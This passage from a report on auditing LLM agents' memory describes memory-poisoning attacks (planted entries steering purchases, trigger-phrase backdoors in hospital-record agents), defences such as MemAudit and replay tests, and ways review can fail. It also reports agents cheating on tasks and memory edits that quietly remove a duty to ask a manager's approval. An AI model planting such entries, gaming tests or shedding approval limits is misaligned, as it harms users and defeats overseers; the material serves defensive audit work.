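All four memories are true, come from the agent's own work and describe events or habits. An auditor who reads them one at a time will find no stated priority and no lesson about skipping a check, but an agent that reads them together before an urgent paper order may well place it without asking.

*Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* (Dabas, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) reports that ordinary stored preferences, such as being careful with money or impatient, changed the settings agents chose for their tools in situations where the preferences didn't apply. Across eight models, the rate of worse settings was 0.38 to 0.83 with such memories and 0.05 to 0.12 with neutral ones. In the overwork experiment, notes that rarely mentioned politics also shifted political attitudes. Neither study tested many small entries building up over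 months, so it is unknown how often that changes an agent's behaviour.

To find such a pattern, the auditor can sort entries by the decision they affect instead of by date or subject. All four entries above concern whether to wait for approval, and all favour not waiting. The next step is to check the raw records for evidence in favour of waiting that the agent could have stored but didn't.

Suppose the order log contains fifteen notable approval requests. Nine delayed an order and six caught a mistake, such as a wrong quantity. The agent's memory mentions all nine delays and none of the mistakes. If the agent had picked nine of the fifteen events at random, the probability of picking exactly the nine delays would be:

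1 / C(15, 9) = 1 / 5,005

Here C(15, 9) is the number of ways to choose nine events from fifteen. Such a one-sided selection is very unlikely to have happened by chance, but it doesn't prove that the agent was trying to avoid approval. It may have recorded delays because the manager complained about late deliveries. Whatever the reason, the agent will read a one-sided account of approval's effects in later sessions.

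Comparing dated copies of the memory can expose changes that are too gradual to notice in any one copy. Suppose an entry about approval reads as follows in three copies:

- **March:** "Always ask the manager first"
- **June:** "Ask the manager first for large orders"
- **September:** "Tell the manager about large orders"

A series of small edits to an agent's memory can remove a limit on the agent, even though each edit might pass as tidying up. For example, an auditor who compares the September copy only with the June copy sees one changed verb, while a comparison with the March copy shows that the requirement to get permission has disappeared. Auditors should therefore keep a copy that a person has reviewed, and compare every later copy with both that one and the one before it. They should first read deletions and rewordings of anything that limits the agent, because missing entries are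 harder to notice than new ones.

For a large store, software can help to pick out what to compare. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) uses "goal drift" for behaviour that moves away from the original instructions because of biases that build up in memory, and proposes estimating how far memory in general has drifted by its distance from a trusted reference. An embedding model E turns each text into a vector, as in memory search. If M is the current memory and K the reference copy, the distance can be written as:

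drift = 1 − sim(E(M), E(K))

Here sim is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. The measure takes little compute, but it tracks all changes in meaning, and most of them are harmless. A hundred new entries about printer paper could move the score further than the change from "ask" to "tell". The measure will work better on the few entries about permissions, priorities and the agent's role than on the whole store.

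### Aims that appear in no entry

An agent's memory can show only the aims that the agent writes down. Its notes don't contain the dispositions it acquired in training or the changes that learning on the job makes to its weights. The agent might also leave an aim out because it expects someone to read the file.

In the first round of Vaid's team experiment, 133 of 408 agents cheated even though their shared file was empty. An auditor who read the file beforehand would have found no sign of the problem. The cheating came from how the model responded to its task and to the sentence about acceptance in its instructions.

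The same memory can also lead one model to misbehave and another to behave well. With one accepted cheat in the shared file, GPT-5.6 Luna cheated in 96% of cases and GPT-5.6 Terra, a related model, in 58%. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated after seeing an accepted cheat, and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. If the office switches its purchasing agent to a new model and keeps the memory file, the auditor should review the file again, even if nobody has changed it.

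## Testing whether a memory changes what the agent does

An auditor who finds "Always ask the manager first" in the purchasing agent's memory file can't tell from the file alone whether the line affects what the agent does. The agent may never retrieve the line when it places an order, or it may retrieve the line and order without asking.

Memory systems often fail to retrieve a fact when a task depends on it. *Keep It InMind* (2026), a benchmark, gave memory systems a fact about a user, followed by 38 unrelated sessions. When asked for the fact directly, most systems recalled it almost perfectly. When a request depended on the fact without mentioning it, the fact reached the model in only 0.8 to 12% of runs, depending on the search method. One system could state that the user had a tree-nut allergy, but then recommended macarons, which contain almonds. Asking an agent what it remembers can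 therefore make its memory look far more useful than it is. Agents that have to look up memories themselves may also not do so. In a small evaluation, *Delivery, Not Storage* (2026) found that coding agents almost never chose to consult a memory store, even a full one.

An agent may also ignore an entry it receives. *When Does Memory Help?* measured this with tasks such as paying a refund whose amount had been agreed with the customer in an earlier session. Software checked that the amount appeared nowhere else, and agents without memory failed every such task. In 55 sessions, the fact had changed and retrieval gave GPT-4.1 mini the latest value, but the agent acted on that value in only 30. Some of these failures occurred because retrieval also returned outdated values. But even an agent with a complete, accurate transcript failed to use up to half of the facts when a task required several.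 The scoring software sometimes missed a fact the agent had used, so the true failure rates are probably a little lower.

### Altering the memory and comparing behaviour

To measure experience faithfulness, or how far an agent's behaviour depends on the content of its memory, an auditor alters the memory, holds everything else fixed and compares what the agent does. In the notation of the memory loop:

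y = model(x, R(M, x))

y′ = model(x, R(M′, x))

M′ is the store after the auditor alters it. If y′ differs from y by more than the agent's ordinary variation between runs, the agent's behaviour depends on what the auditor altered.

Holding everything else fixed is hard when an agent takes many steps. *Beyond Skill Evolution* (2026) notes that rerunning a whole task is expensive, and that later steps may diverge for reasons unrelated to the alteration. Its method keeps the run identical up to one decision, changes only the text the model sees at that point, and compares several answers from each version. For the purchasing agent, the auditor would replay the same request and supplier pages up to the choice of supplier before altering the entry.

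The timing of the alteration matters too. *Don't Lose the Thread* (2026) describes editing an agent's working notes by hand during tasks that the agent would otherwise have completed. The agent followed an altered plan to the end when the edit came just after it wrote the plan. It often noticed edits made to its notes later in a run, because the conversation still contained evidence against the new version, though the paper does not measure how often. To learn how an entry from an earlier session affects the agent, an auditor should alter it before the new session starts, when nothing in the conversation can expose the change.

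### What happened when researchers corrupted agents' memories

Zhao and colleagues applied this test to 13 models on nine benchmarks, which covered question answering, mathematics, household tasks in a simulated home, and tasks on websites. They used four memory systems, none of which changes the model's weights:

- **ExpeL** collects successful and failed runs in advance, draws general insights from them, and keeps the successful runs as examples.
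- **Dynamic Cheatsheet** updates a short collection of methods and partial solutions after each task, and also retrieves past answers.
- **ReasoningBank** stores only condensed lessons from past successes and failures.
- **G-Memory** gives a team of agents a shared store of raw records and condensed lessons.

The researchers altered raw records in three ways and condensed lessons in four.

| Alteration | Raw records | Condensed lessons |
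|---|---|---|
| Empty | Delete the records but leave the heading that introduces them | Delete the lessons but leave the heading |
| Shuffle | Put the steps of each past run in random order | Not used, since lessons have no order |
| Irrelevant | Substitute runs from unrelated tasks | Substitute unrelated remarks, such as one about art and human creativity |
| Corrupt | Not used | Damage key words so that the lesson no longer makes sense |
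| Filler | Not used | Substitute meaningless characters |

In one experiment, a team of agents using G-Memory and the model Qwen3-235B completed 78.4% of 134 household tasks with its memory intact. When the researchers replaced the raw records that people had selected with records of unrelated tasks, success fell to 47.8%. When they replaced the condensed lessons with meaningless characters, the team completed 77.6%, one task fewer. With GPT-5.2, success fell from 75.4% to 47.0% when the researchers shuffled the steps in the team's own past runs, but changed little when they tampered with the lessons.

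With ExpeL's memory, Claude Sonnet 4.6 correctly answered 53% of one set of 100 questions. When the researchers altered the lessons, it answered between 47% and 56% correctly. With 100 questions, chance alone could produce differences of that size. Across six Qwen3 models, the larger ones performed better but weren't more faithful to their lessons, and the gap between raw records and lessons remained.

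The researchers suggest that the lessons may be too vague or may not fit the task. In one case, a shopper asked for Anker chargers. The agent's first search page showed none, so it followed a lesson about handling missing results and told the shopper there were none. Without its lessons, the agent submitted the search properly and found several models.

The Anker case shows that lessons can change what an agent does. If lessons help agents complete some tasks but cause them to fail about as many others, the average success rate will stay the same. The study's averages are therefore strong evidence that the lessons' content contributed little to success, but weaker evidence that agents ignored it.

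The model may also give lessons little weight internally. For the Qwen3 models, the researchers estimated how much each part of the prompt contributed to the output at each layer. Condensed lessons contributed little throughout, raw records contributed a moderate amount, and the agent's own steps in the current task dominated in the later layers. These estimates are rough because the researchers used an approximation to save computing power.

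The third explanation is that some tasks don't require memory. On two sets of 100 questions that require combining several facts, Qwen3-32B scored 62 and 48 with its memory intact. With altered memory, it scored 63 to 65 on the first set and 43 to 47 on the second, regardless of the kind of memory or alteration. The model seems to have relied on what it had learned in training.

### Why a planted preference can work when a lesson doesn't

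These results seem to conflict with the memory-poisoning experiments by Pulipaka and colleagues, in which a retrieved false preference or instruction steered 60 to 89% of related agent tasks. Two differences between the kinds of entry could explain the apparent conflict.

General lessons often describe something a model would do anyway. For example, one of ExpeL's lessons was to look up the exact name when search results were ambiguous. A personal fact or instruction, by contrast, supplies information missing from the request. If the manager asks for toner without naming a supplier, the agent can use the memory "This office always buys toner from Brightline" to choose one.

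The other difference is whether the model could manage without the memory. No amount of training could tell it which supplier this office prefers or what refund a customer agreed last week. It already has many of the facts and methods that question-answering benchmarks test. Applied to the purchasing agent, the two differences suggest the following:

| Entry | Could the model manage without it? | Likely effect |
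|---|---|---|
| "This office always buys toner from Brightline" | No, only the office knows its own habits | Large |
| "Norden ships in two days" | Partly, if the supplier's website gives delivery times | Depends on what else the agent reads |
| "Compare prices before you order" | Yes, it would probably do this anyway | Small |

The studies also measured different things. Zhao and colleagues counted completed tasks, while Pulipaka and colleagues checked whether the agent did what the attacker wanted. An agent that buys toner from Brightline because of a planted entry has still completed the order, so the task success rate would not reveal the entry's influence.

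Training may matter as well. In *Coding Agent Memory Post-training* (2026), researchers trained an agent to use its own notes. They then paused its runs at the point where the program cleared the agent's context, and continued each run with the notes intact, blank or swapped for notes from another task. Blank notes lowered average success by 14.1 percentage points and swapped notes by 11.5. The model couldn't have known the notes' content from training, because they concerned the task in progress. This result fits both explanations.

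An agent can act on a false memory even when it knows the right answer. *Beyond the Shadows of Plato's Cave* (2026) describes an agent whose memory had linked the word "Tuesday" with doubling a total. Given a new problem that asked only for the total, the agent recognised that the answer was 61 but doubled it to 122.

None of these experiments varied the type of entry and the model's prior knowledge separately, so this way of reconciling their results is plausible but unproven. An auditor can use it to decide which entries to test first, but not to predict what a particular entry will do.

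### Testing a single entry

To test the Brightline entry, the auditor could proceed as follows:

1. Choose a request that the entry should affect, such as "Order more toner".
2. Prepare one copy of the store with the entry and one without it.
3. Prepare a third copy in which an unrelated entry of similar length is missing.
4. Replay the request several times with each copy, using a dummy ordering tool so that no real purchase goes through.
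5. Compare which supplier the agent chose, not just whether it completed the order.

The third copy works like a placebo in a drug trial. If removing an unrelated entry changes the agent's choice as often as removing the Brightline entry does, the Brightline entry isn't the cause. *ReplayRCA* (2026), a benchmark for diagnosing agents' failures, scores every proposed cause by comparing it with a placebo change at the same step.

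Repeated runs are necessary because a model can give different answers to the same request. Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ReplayLens*, correct for this by subtracting the variation within each version from the difference between versions. If D(a, b) is the probability that a run with version a and a run with version b lead to different decisions, then:

effect = D(with, without) − ½ [D(with, with) + D(without, without)]

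Suppose there are only two suppliers, and the agent chooses Brightline in 90% of runs with the entry and 30% of runs without it. A run with the entry and a run without it disagree 66% of the time. Two runs with the entry disagree 18% of the time, and two runs without it disagree 42% of the time. The average of those last two rates is 30%, so the corrected effect is 0.66 − 0.30 = 0.36. With two options, it is simpler to report the rise from 30% to 90%, but the formula also works when the agent has many options.

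Removing an entry shows whether it matters, but not which part of it the agent uses. *ReplayLens* therefore rearranged records instead of deleting them. It gave GPT-6 Astra a log of past choices between four ways of selecting data, with a score for each choice, and asked it to choose again. Swapping the scores between choices had a corrected effect of 0.81. Moving each choice and its score together to a different place in the log didn't change the model's decisions, so the model was following the scores rather than the order of the records.

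An auditor could use the same method on the purchasing agent by swapping the recorded delivery times of Norden and Brightline. If the agent then switches supplier for urgent orders, it is using the times. If it stays with Norden, it may be relying on the name or on something elsewhere in memory.

New evidence can undo some of the damage from a false record. In another *ReplayLens* experiment, an agent used a log of earlier attempts and their test results to choose a repair for faulty code. Swapping the results changed the first repair it tried in 60% of tasks. Its final choice changed in only 17%, because it could test repairs before submitting one. Its score on hidden tests still fell from 100% to 87.5%.

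Entries that would reassure an overseer need the same test. To test "Always ask the manager first", the auditor should give the agent an urgent order, where waiting has a downside. If the agent asks just as often without the entry, something else makes it ask, perhaps its training or its main instructions. If the agent skips approval with the entry in place, the entry isn't a safeguard.

### Finding the entry behind a harmful action

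Often the auditor starts with a harmful action and has to find the entry that caused it. Tan, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *MemAudit*, developed a method for this that combines replays with a search for contradictions. It has five steps:

1. **Collect harmful events.** For each one, record the request q, the agent's output y and the entries it retrieved. A scoring rule h gives 1 if the output was harmful and 0 if not.
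2. **Remove and replay.** Take one retrieved entry m out of the store, run retrieval again, and let the agent answer the same request.
3. **Score each entry's influence.** Subtract the harm after removal from the original harm, and add up the results over all the events.
4. **Look for contradictions.** Build a graph that links entries with similar meanings. A small language model judges whether linked entries contradict each other, and an entry scores higher the more it conflicts with similar ones.
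5. **Combine the scores and remove the worst entries.** Rank all the entries by a weighted average, remove those at the top together, and run the tasks again.

For one event, the influence score is:

influence(m) = h(q, y) − h(q, model(q, R(M without m, q)))

The contradiction score adds up, over all neighbours n of m in the graph, how strongly the two entries conflict, w, multiplied by how similar they are:

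contradiction(m) = Σ w(m, n) × sim(m, n)

After rescaling both scores so that they are comparable, the final ranking uses:

suspicion(m) = α × influence(m) + (1 − α) × contradiction(m)

The researchers set α to 0.6, which gives influence slightly more weight. They score every entry before removing any, because an early deletion would change the results of later replays.

They tested the method against an attack that plants entries through ordinary requests to the agent. In the question-answering task, the planted entries contained instructions to shift the answer to a wrong label whenever a question included the word "food". In a shopping task, which used an agent called RAP, the planted entries redirected people looking for toothbrushes to one company's product, and the attack counted as successful only if the agent bought that product. Planted entries made up 20% of the memory store in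 the first task and 15% in the second. The table shows the attack's success rate in percent.

| Task and model | Before the audit | Influence score only | Contradiction score only | Both scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, GPT-4o | 70.0 | 32.0 | 46.0 | 0.0 |
| Questions, GPT-4o mini | 50.0 | 34.0 | 32.0 | 0.0 |
| Questions, DeepSeek | 70.0 | 28.0 | 49.0 | 10.0 |
| Shopping, GPT-4o | 83.3 | 48.3 | 47.2 | 0.0 |
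| Shopping, GPT-4o mini | 80.0 | 46.1 | 45.0 | 0.0 |
| Shopping, DeepSeek | 80.0 | 45.6 | 50.0 | 0.0 |

Using both scores together removed nearly all of the attack, but neither was enough alone. Deleting the same number of entries at random left the attack on GPT-4o about as successful as before. The paper reports 10% for DeepSeek on the question task in its main results but 0% elsewhere, for the same share of planted entries.

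The results depend heavily on the weight, α. The attack on GPT-4o in the question task still succeeded 34% of the time with α at 0.4 and 29% with α at 0.8. An auditor with a different store wouldn't know the best value in advance. The researchers also measured success on the same tasks they had used to find the harmful events, and they tested only older models.

The method failed when planted entries were common. In the question task, it stopped the attack completely when planted entries made up 20% of the store, apart from the doubtful DeepSeek result. At 25%, the attack succeeded 40 to 70% of the time after the audit, and at 50% it succeeded 90 to 100% of the time. In the shopping task, the method worked at 15% and failed at 24%. With so many planted entries, removing one left others that could cause the same harm. The planted entries were also consistent with one another, so they no longer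 stood out as contradictions.

A true entry can also get a high contradiction score. Suppose the store holds four old notes that list Norden's shipping time as two days and one new, correct note that lists it as six. The new note conflicts with four others and each old note with only one, so the new note would rank as the most suspicious. An auditor should read the top-ranked entries and check their sources before removing any.

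### When a copy hides the cause

The influence score can fail when memory holds even one extra copy of an entry. Suppose the purchasing agent buys toner from Brightline against the manager's wishes, and the auditor counts that order as harmful. If the Brightline entry appears once in memory, removing it makes the agent choose another supplier. Harm falls from 1 to 0, so the entry's influence is 1.

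Suppose the agent also saved the sentence to the shared team store. If the auditor removes only the first copy, the agent reads the second and still orders from Brightline, so the first copy scores 1 − 1 = 0. The second scores 0 for the same reason. An auditor who relied on these scores would judge both copies harmless, although they are the only cause of the order. Removing both at once reduces the harm to 0, which shows that they cause the order.

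The same problem affects other uses of this test. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) finds that removing agents one at a time gives misleading scores when each agent has an identical clone. *Constraint-Data-Value-Maximization* (2026) shows that removing one training example from a group of similar ones can leave a model's decisions unchanged, in which case every example in the group scores zero.

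One remedy is the Shapley value, a method from game theory that averages an item's effect over every order in which the items could be added. Let v be the harm when the store holds only the listed copies, so v is 0 with no copies and 1 with either or both. The first copy's share is:

½ [v(first) − v(none)] + ½ [v(both) − v(second)] = ½ (1 − 0) + ½ (1 − 1) = ½

The second copy also gets ½. *Quantifying Model Uniqueness in Heterogeneous AI Ecosystems* (2026) works through the same case with two identical AI models and treats the result as a weakness, because the score doesn't reveal that either model is redundant. But an auditor looking for the cause of harm can use a score that assigns some of the blame to both copies. Calculating the scores exactly requires a replay for every combination of entries, so ten entries need at least 1,024 replays.

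It is cheaper to remove all the entries on one subject together, and then restore them one at a time. This can also separate copies from entries that cause harm only in combination. In the earlier example of a combination, "Brightline is the approved toner supplier" and "Approved suppliers don't need a manager's sign-off" together lead the agent to order without asking. *MemPoison* gives a formula for the interaction between two entries, where Δ is the change in the agent's response when the auditor removes the entries in brackets:

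interaction = Δ(first) + Δ(second) − Δ(both)

For these simple cases, the results are:

| | Two copies of one entry | Two entries that work together |
|---|---|---|
| Remove either one | Harm continues (0) | Harm stops (1) |
| Remove both | Harm stops (1) | Harm stops (1) |
| Interaction | 0 + 0 − 1 = −1 | 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 |
| Restore either one alone | Harm returns | Harm doesn't return |

A negative result suggests that the auditor should look for more copies, while a positive result suggests that each entry is harmless without the other. In *MemPoison*'s tests, removing all the pieces of a combined attack turned 88.9% of the corrupted responses back into correct ones.

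Information other than a memory entry can also serve as the backup copy. *Cited but Unused* (2026) used deletion tests to judge whether models' claims came from the passages they were given. Deleting one passage at a time gave an AUROC of 0.54 to 0.67, where 0.5 is chance. The researchers explain that a model can often produce the same claim from another passage or from its training. The purchasing agent's order history could have the same effect. After six months of orders from Brightline, the agent might choose Brightline even if the auditor removed every copy of the entry. The auditor should therefore replay the first suspicious order, using the store as it was on that day.

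### What these tests require

An auditor needs a log of the entries the model received for each decision, since rerunning retrieval later may return different ones. The auditor then only has to replay the logged entries. The replay is still necessary because *MemPoison* recorded cases in which an agent retrieved a planted entry that had no effect on its response.

The auditor also has to be able to replay what the agent did. *ReplayRCA* does this by restoring a simulated environment to an earlier state and storing copies of everything the agent observed. For the purchasing agent, the auditor would need saved copies of the supplier pages, because prices will have changed. The replay also has to use the same model, and *ReplayLens* warns that a provider's updates can change a hosted model's behaviour between tests.

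Repeating each test requires many runs. If an auditor investigates 20 orders, the agent retrieved five entries for each, and the auditor replays each removal ten times, that takes 1,000 runs before testing any pairs of entries. *MemPoison* repeated each test five times, and Tan and colleagues averaged their results over ten runs.

MemAudit also works only if someone has noticed the harm. The manager might never question an order from Brightline if the toner arrived on time, and then there would be no event to replay. *ConMem* (2026) doesn't depend on a known failure. It gives an AI judge two answers to a later request, one written with a memory and one without, and asks the judge whether the memory changed the answer and whether the change was useful, unnecessary, neutral or risky. The result depends on the judge, which has to recognise a risky change without seeing its consequences.

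*Causal Intervention-Based Memory Selection for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) runs the test when the agent is about to use a memory. Its software checks how each candidate memory affects the answer and passes on only those that consistently improve it. In its experiments, the model never adopted a poisoned memory. But every request requires extra runs, and the software needs some way to tell a better answer from a worse one. For a toner order, that again depends on knowing whether the office really prefers Brightline.

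## Deciding who reads the memory, how much and how often

Replaying an order dozens of times to test one entry makes sense only if somebody suspects that entry, so a person or a program has to read the memory first. For the purchasing agent, the reader could be the manager who uses it, the office IT department that operates it, the company that developed it, or another AI model.

### What each reader can judge

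| Reader | What they know or see | What they would probably catch | What they would probably miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | Their own habits, wishes and instructions | "This office always buys toner from Brightline", if the office has no regular supplier | A wrong delivery time for a firm they rarely use |
| Operator | The logs, including what the agent was reading when it saved an entry | An entry that the agent saved with a supplier's page open | Whether the manager does prefer that supplier |
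| Developer | The code and, with permission, many customers' agents | The same odd sentence in hundreds of stores, or a fault that stops entries from merging | Facts about any one office |
| Another AI model | As much text as its access allows | Entries that contradict each other or have no basis in the records | Anything that the records don't contain |

An outside auditor has only the access that the others grant, and usually needs the user's help to judge entries about the user.

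Developers can look across many agents and find patterns that a single user would miss. Microsoft could detect the companies that plant recommendations because it searched many people's email, while any one user would have seen only a single odd line in their own memory.

An AI model can read far more than a person but can't always tell whether what it reads is true. *Forgetting is Not Always Bad* (Liu, Liang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a planted entry in the memory of an agent that handles medical records. The entry states that Patient B's data is stored under Patient A, so the agent should look there for Patient B's prescriptions. This could be a real quirk of the hospital's database, and only someone who knows the database can tell whether it is.

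Whoever reads an agent's memory also sees the private information in it. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,050 memory entries from ChatGPT histories donated by 80 users. Of these entries, 28% contained personal data as defined by European law, and 52% contained psychological information, such as a fear of failure over career decisions. An operator can often avoid reading such entries by first checking the log of when and from what source the agent saved each one, and opening the text only when something looks wrong.

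### What is known about users as readers

Users know the most about themselves, but they would mostly be checking entries they never asked the agent to save. In the study by Dash and colleagues, ChatGPT saved only 84 of the 2,050 entries (4%) in response to a request to remember something. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (Zaman and Hoque, 2026), a study of 1,057 users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, found that users had not requested more than 95% of entries.

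Both studies identified requests by searching the user's preceding message for phrases such as "remember this", so they may have missed requests worded differently. Still, they found nearly the same figure in two separate groups of users. The figure covers ChatGPT's individual saved memories but not its newer automatic summaries, which users have even less reason to know about.

Interviews suggest that some users don't clearly understand what the assistant keeps. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory*, spoke to 18 people in China, most of them students, about ChatGPT's memory. Some thought it lasted only for one conversation, and others thought their chats were used to train the model. One participant had switched the feature on and "never opened the management interface". Another could delete a memory on screen but doubted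 that it disappeared from the company's database. The sample is small, young and well educated, so it shows that these misunderstandings exist but not how common they are.

No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have measured how often people open their memory page or how many wrong entries they notice there. The audit of the chat companion Lita suggests that people may miss memory problems, since Lita's users did not notice that it was discarding most of its observations about them.

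Users who do check the memory will probably find most entries accurate. Dash and colleagues judged 84% to be directly grounded in what the user had said. But the errors can matter. Zaman and Hoque found that ChatGPT turned passing symptoms into lasting diagnostic traits. A user who had a bad week can see at once that an entry describing a chronic illness is wrong, but an operator would have no reason to doubt it.

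Users are less reliable at judging whether they ever said something. In *The AI Memory Gap*, Zindulka, Goller and colleagues (2026) had 184 people think up solutions to problems and write a sentence about each, sometimes alone and sometimes with a chatbot. A week later, they had to say which ideas and sentences were their own. They did worst when the work was mixed. If the chatbot had supplied the idea and the participant had written the sentence, the odds of identifying the idea's source correctly were 95% lower than for unaided work. For example, someone who was right 95 times out of 100 on unaided work would be right about 49 times out of 100 on this mixed work.

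The participants also overestimated how well they had done, by 12% for ideas and 6% for sentences. The experiment didn't involve memory entries, but a conversation with an assistant is the same kind of mixed work. If the purchasing agent suggested Brightline and the manager replied with a question about prices, the manager might later accept "The manager suggested Brightline" as true. The user's recollection is therefore weak evidence of what they said, though it is good evidence of what they prefer. A search of the transcript can settle what they said.

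### How much there is to read

The 2,050 entries that Dash and colleagues studied belonged to 65 of the 80 users, an average of about 32 each. Most people could read that many in a few minutes. An agent that works all day can produce far more, depending on the model.

For its November 2026 report on agent memory, Anthropic had its models play Pokémon Red, a video game in which badges mark the player's progress, and gave each one a folder for notes. 机器之心's *会做梦的AI，记性反而更好？* (2026), a Chinese-language account of the report, compares the folders after about 10,000 steps. Claude Sonnet 3.7, an older model, had written 413 files in 225 folders, including one for every battle, item and character it met, and had won one badge. Claude Fable 5 had nine files in two folders, plus an overview file, and four badges. (Lorica (2026), in *8 Ways to Make Agent Memory Earn Its Keep*, counts the overview file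 too and gives the total as ten.)

Sonnet's notes kept going out of date, and it spent more and more time managing them. At one point it created six files and deleted nine in 17 steps without making a move in the game. Fable 5 wrote down only what the screen didn't show, such as plans and tested strategies. A person could therefore read one agent's memory in an afternoon but not the other's, even though both did the same job. The comparison doesn't prove that shorter notes caused the better play, because Fable 5 is a much more capable model.

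A short memory file still needs careful reading because each entry matters more. Fable 5 failed seven times to catch one creature, then changed the timing of its button presses, succeeded immediately, and saved the new timing as a rule, though a single success is weak evidence that the timing was the cause.

A crude limit on what an agent saves, meant to shorten the auditor's reading, can make the memory much less useful to the agent. When Anthropic told two of its models to record only failures, they lost most of the benefit of having memory. Condensing can also increase the amount to read. In another Anthropic test, Claude turned ten documents totaling 115 kilobytes into 203 kilobytes of linked notes, so an auditor would have had less to read in the originals.

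If nobody can read everything, the obvious fallback is a random sample, but samples are poor at finding rare problems. Suppose a store holds N entries, b of them bad, and the auditor reads n at random. The chance of finding at least one bad entry is:

P(at least one) = 1 − C(N − b, n) / C(N, n)

As before, C counts the possible selections. With 2 bad entries among 400 and a sample of 40, this gives:

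1 − (360 × 359) / (400 × 399) ≈ 0.19

The auditor would miss both bad entries about four times out of five. They would need to read about 117 entries for an even chance of finding at least one, and 311 for a 95% chance, at which point they might as well read them all.

Choosing which entries to read helps much more than reading a few extra. Suppose 50 of the 400 entries concern money, suppliers or permissions, and both bad entries are among them. An auditor who reads 40 of those 50 has a 96% chance of finding at least one. If neither bad entry is in that group, the chance is zero, so the auditor should draw part of the sample at random from all 400.

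The auditor could also start with the entries that the agent retrieves most. Lorica describes a framework that passed only six entries to the model before each puzzle. The right rule was in the store 154 times but among those six only 40 times. Reading the most-used entries first finds those that shape daily behaviour, but it would miss an entry that someone planted for one rare request.

### AI models as readers

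An AI reader can go through all 400 entries, but the results depend heavily on how often it raises a false alarm. Suppose it catches 90% of bad entries and wrongly flags 5% of good ones:

flags = (2 × 0.9) + (398 × 0.05) = 1.8 + 19.9 ≈ 22

About 2 of the 22 flags are right, but the flags still help a person greatly by reducing the entries to check from 400 to 22. If the reader catches each bad entry independently, there is a 99% chance that at least one is among the 22, compared with 11% for a random sample of the same size. A false-alarm rate of 1% would produce about six flags, and a rate of 20% would produce about 81.

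Those rates are invented, and measured rates vary widely. In the earlier tests, a scanner caught at least 99.9% of poisoned documents that came from fixed templates, but models that checked entries against the conversation history caught only 10 to 41% of the unsupported ones. Even on the simpler question of whether an entry contained personal data, Dash and colleagues found that two people agreed with each other 88% of the time, and GPT-4o's answers matched theirs 74% of the time.

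Liu and colleagues tested an AI auditor that read the entries retrieved for each request and passed on a cleaned version. They told it to act as a security analyst and remove anything manipulative, toxic or incoherent. They tested it on two sets of hospital records, eICU and MIMIC-III, and a set of general-knowledge questions. One attack planted entries activated by a hidden trigger phrase, and the other planted entries through ordinary-looking requests. The table shows the attacks' success rates in percent.

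| Attack and task | GPT-5.4 mini, no auditor | GPT-5.4 mini, auditor | Claude Haiku 4.5, no auditor | Claude Haiku 4.5, auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger phrase, eICU | 100.0 | 100.0 | 62.5 | 47.1 |
| Trigger phrase, MIMIC-III | 100.0 | 37.6 | 37.5 | 2.4 |
| Trigger phrase, general questions | 60.0 | 21.5 | 80.0 | 65.5 |
| Ordinary requests, eICU | 90.7 | 72.7 | 62.5 | 100.0 |
| Ordinary requests, MIMIC-III | 63.4 | 65.3 | 66.7 | 4.2 |
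| Ordinary requests, general questions | 90.8 | 0.0 | 45.6 | 20.8 |

The auditor reduced the attack's success rate in nine of the twelve comparisons, but to below 5% in only three. The paper measures attack success and task accuracy, so it doesn't directly show how often the auditor caught malicious entries or wrongly flagged useful ones. When the attack came through ordinary requests, accuracy was lower with the auditor in three of the six comparisons, in one case falling from 69.5% to 58.3%, possibly because false alarms had led the auditor to remove useful entries.

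The researchers' own method makes small random changes to each entry's vector, measures how the entry responds, and gradually lowers the ranking of unstable entries, all without reading the text. It held the trigger attack to at most 3.7% and the other attack to at most 12%. Both attacks use entries designed to be retrieved, so these results don't show whether the method would detect a plain false sentence about toner.

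An AI reader may do better when it can compare entries with raw records. In the Pokémon experiment, Claude wrongly noted that a building it used as a landmark was on the east side of a mountain. It kept falling back down the same slope and never reached the next city. Anthropic then had Claude check the same notes against the session records. Claude found the mistake, corrected the note and used it to cross the mountain. This is only one case, and the records clearly contradicted the error. The models that caught so few unsupported entries also had the conversation history, so access to the records is not enough.

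An AI reader is therefore most useful for listing the entries that a person should read. Each entry should go to whoever can judge it, so the manager should get entries about the office and the operator those with a strange source.

### When to read

**Review at write time** stops a bad entry before it can affect anything. Augment added this to its coding assistant in 2025. According to the company's *How we built Memory Review* (2025), the assistant drafts a memory, and the user is notified that it is pending and can approve, edit or discard it. Previously, users could check their memories only by opening the raw file now and then. At write time, users still remember the conversation and are less likely to confuse their own words with the assistant's.

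The drawback of asking users to approve each entry before it is saved is the number of interruptions. In the conversations that Dash and colleagues studied, ChatGPT saved about one entry for every 11 user messages. An auditor should also ask what happens to a draft that nobody opens. If the system eventually saves it anyway, the user has a chance to object but no real power of approval.

**Periodic review** covers the whole store and is the only one of these schedules sure to reach an entry that has expired without changing, such as "Norden ships in two days". Its weakness is delay. If someone reviews the store every T days and catches a particular bad entry with probability p each time, the entry survives on average for:

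T × (1/p − ½) days

A bad entry waits half an interval, on average, for its first review, and each miss adds a full interval. With a monthly review that catches 90% of bad entries, it lasts about 18 days. If the reviewer instead reads a random tenth of the store each month and recognises every bad entry they read, each review has a 10% chance of catching it, and it lasts about 285 days. Reading a different tenth each month until the whole store is covered cuts the average to 150 days for the same amount of work.

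**Review of changes** spreads the reading out. If the purchasing agent saves four entries each working day, the operator can read them daily in a couple of minutes instead of having 400 to read after 100 working days. This approach requires a write log, like the one Anthropic provides for Managed Agents, and an occasional comparison with an older copy to catch gradual rewording.

In a **review triggered by a risky action**, such as placing an order, the software shows the manager the entries that the agent retrieved for that action before it goes ahead. There may be only five, and the importance of "This office always buys toner from Brightline" is obvious beside an order for Brightline toner. This method requires a record of what the model received, and someone has to define which actions are risky. It misses harm that involves no such action, like the forgotten rule that made Illingworth's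 research tool leave out preprints for months.

An office could combine these schedules according to what each reviewer knows. The manager would approve new entries about the office's own preferences and see the relevant entries before any large order. The IT department would read each week's changes after an AI model sorted them, and would read the whole store every few months.

### Reviewers who approve everything

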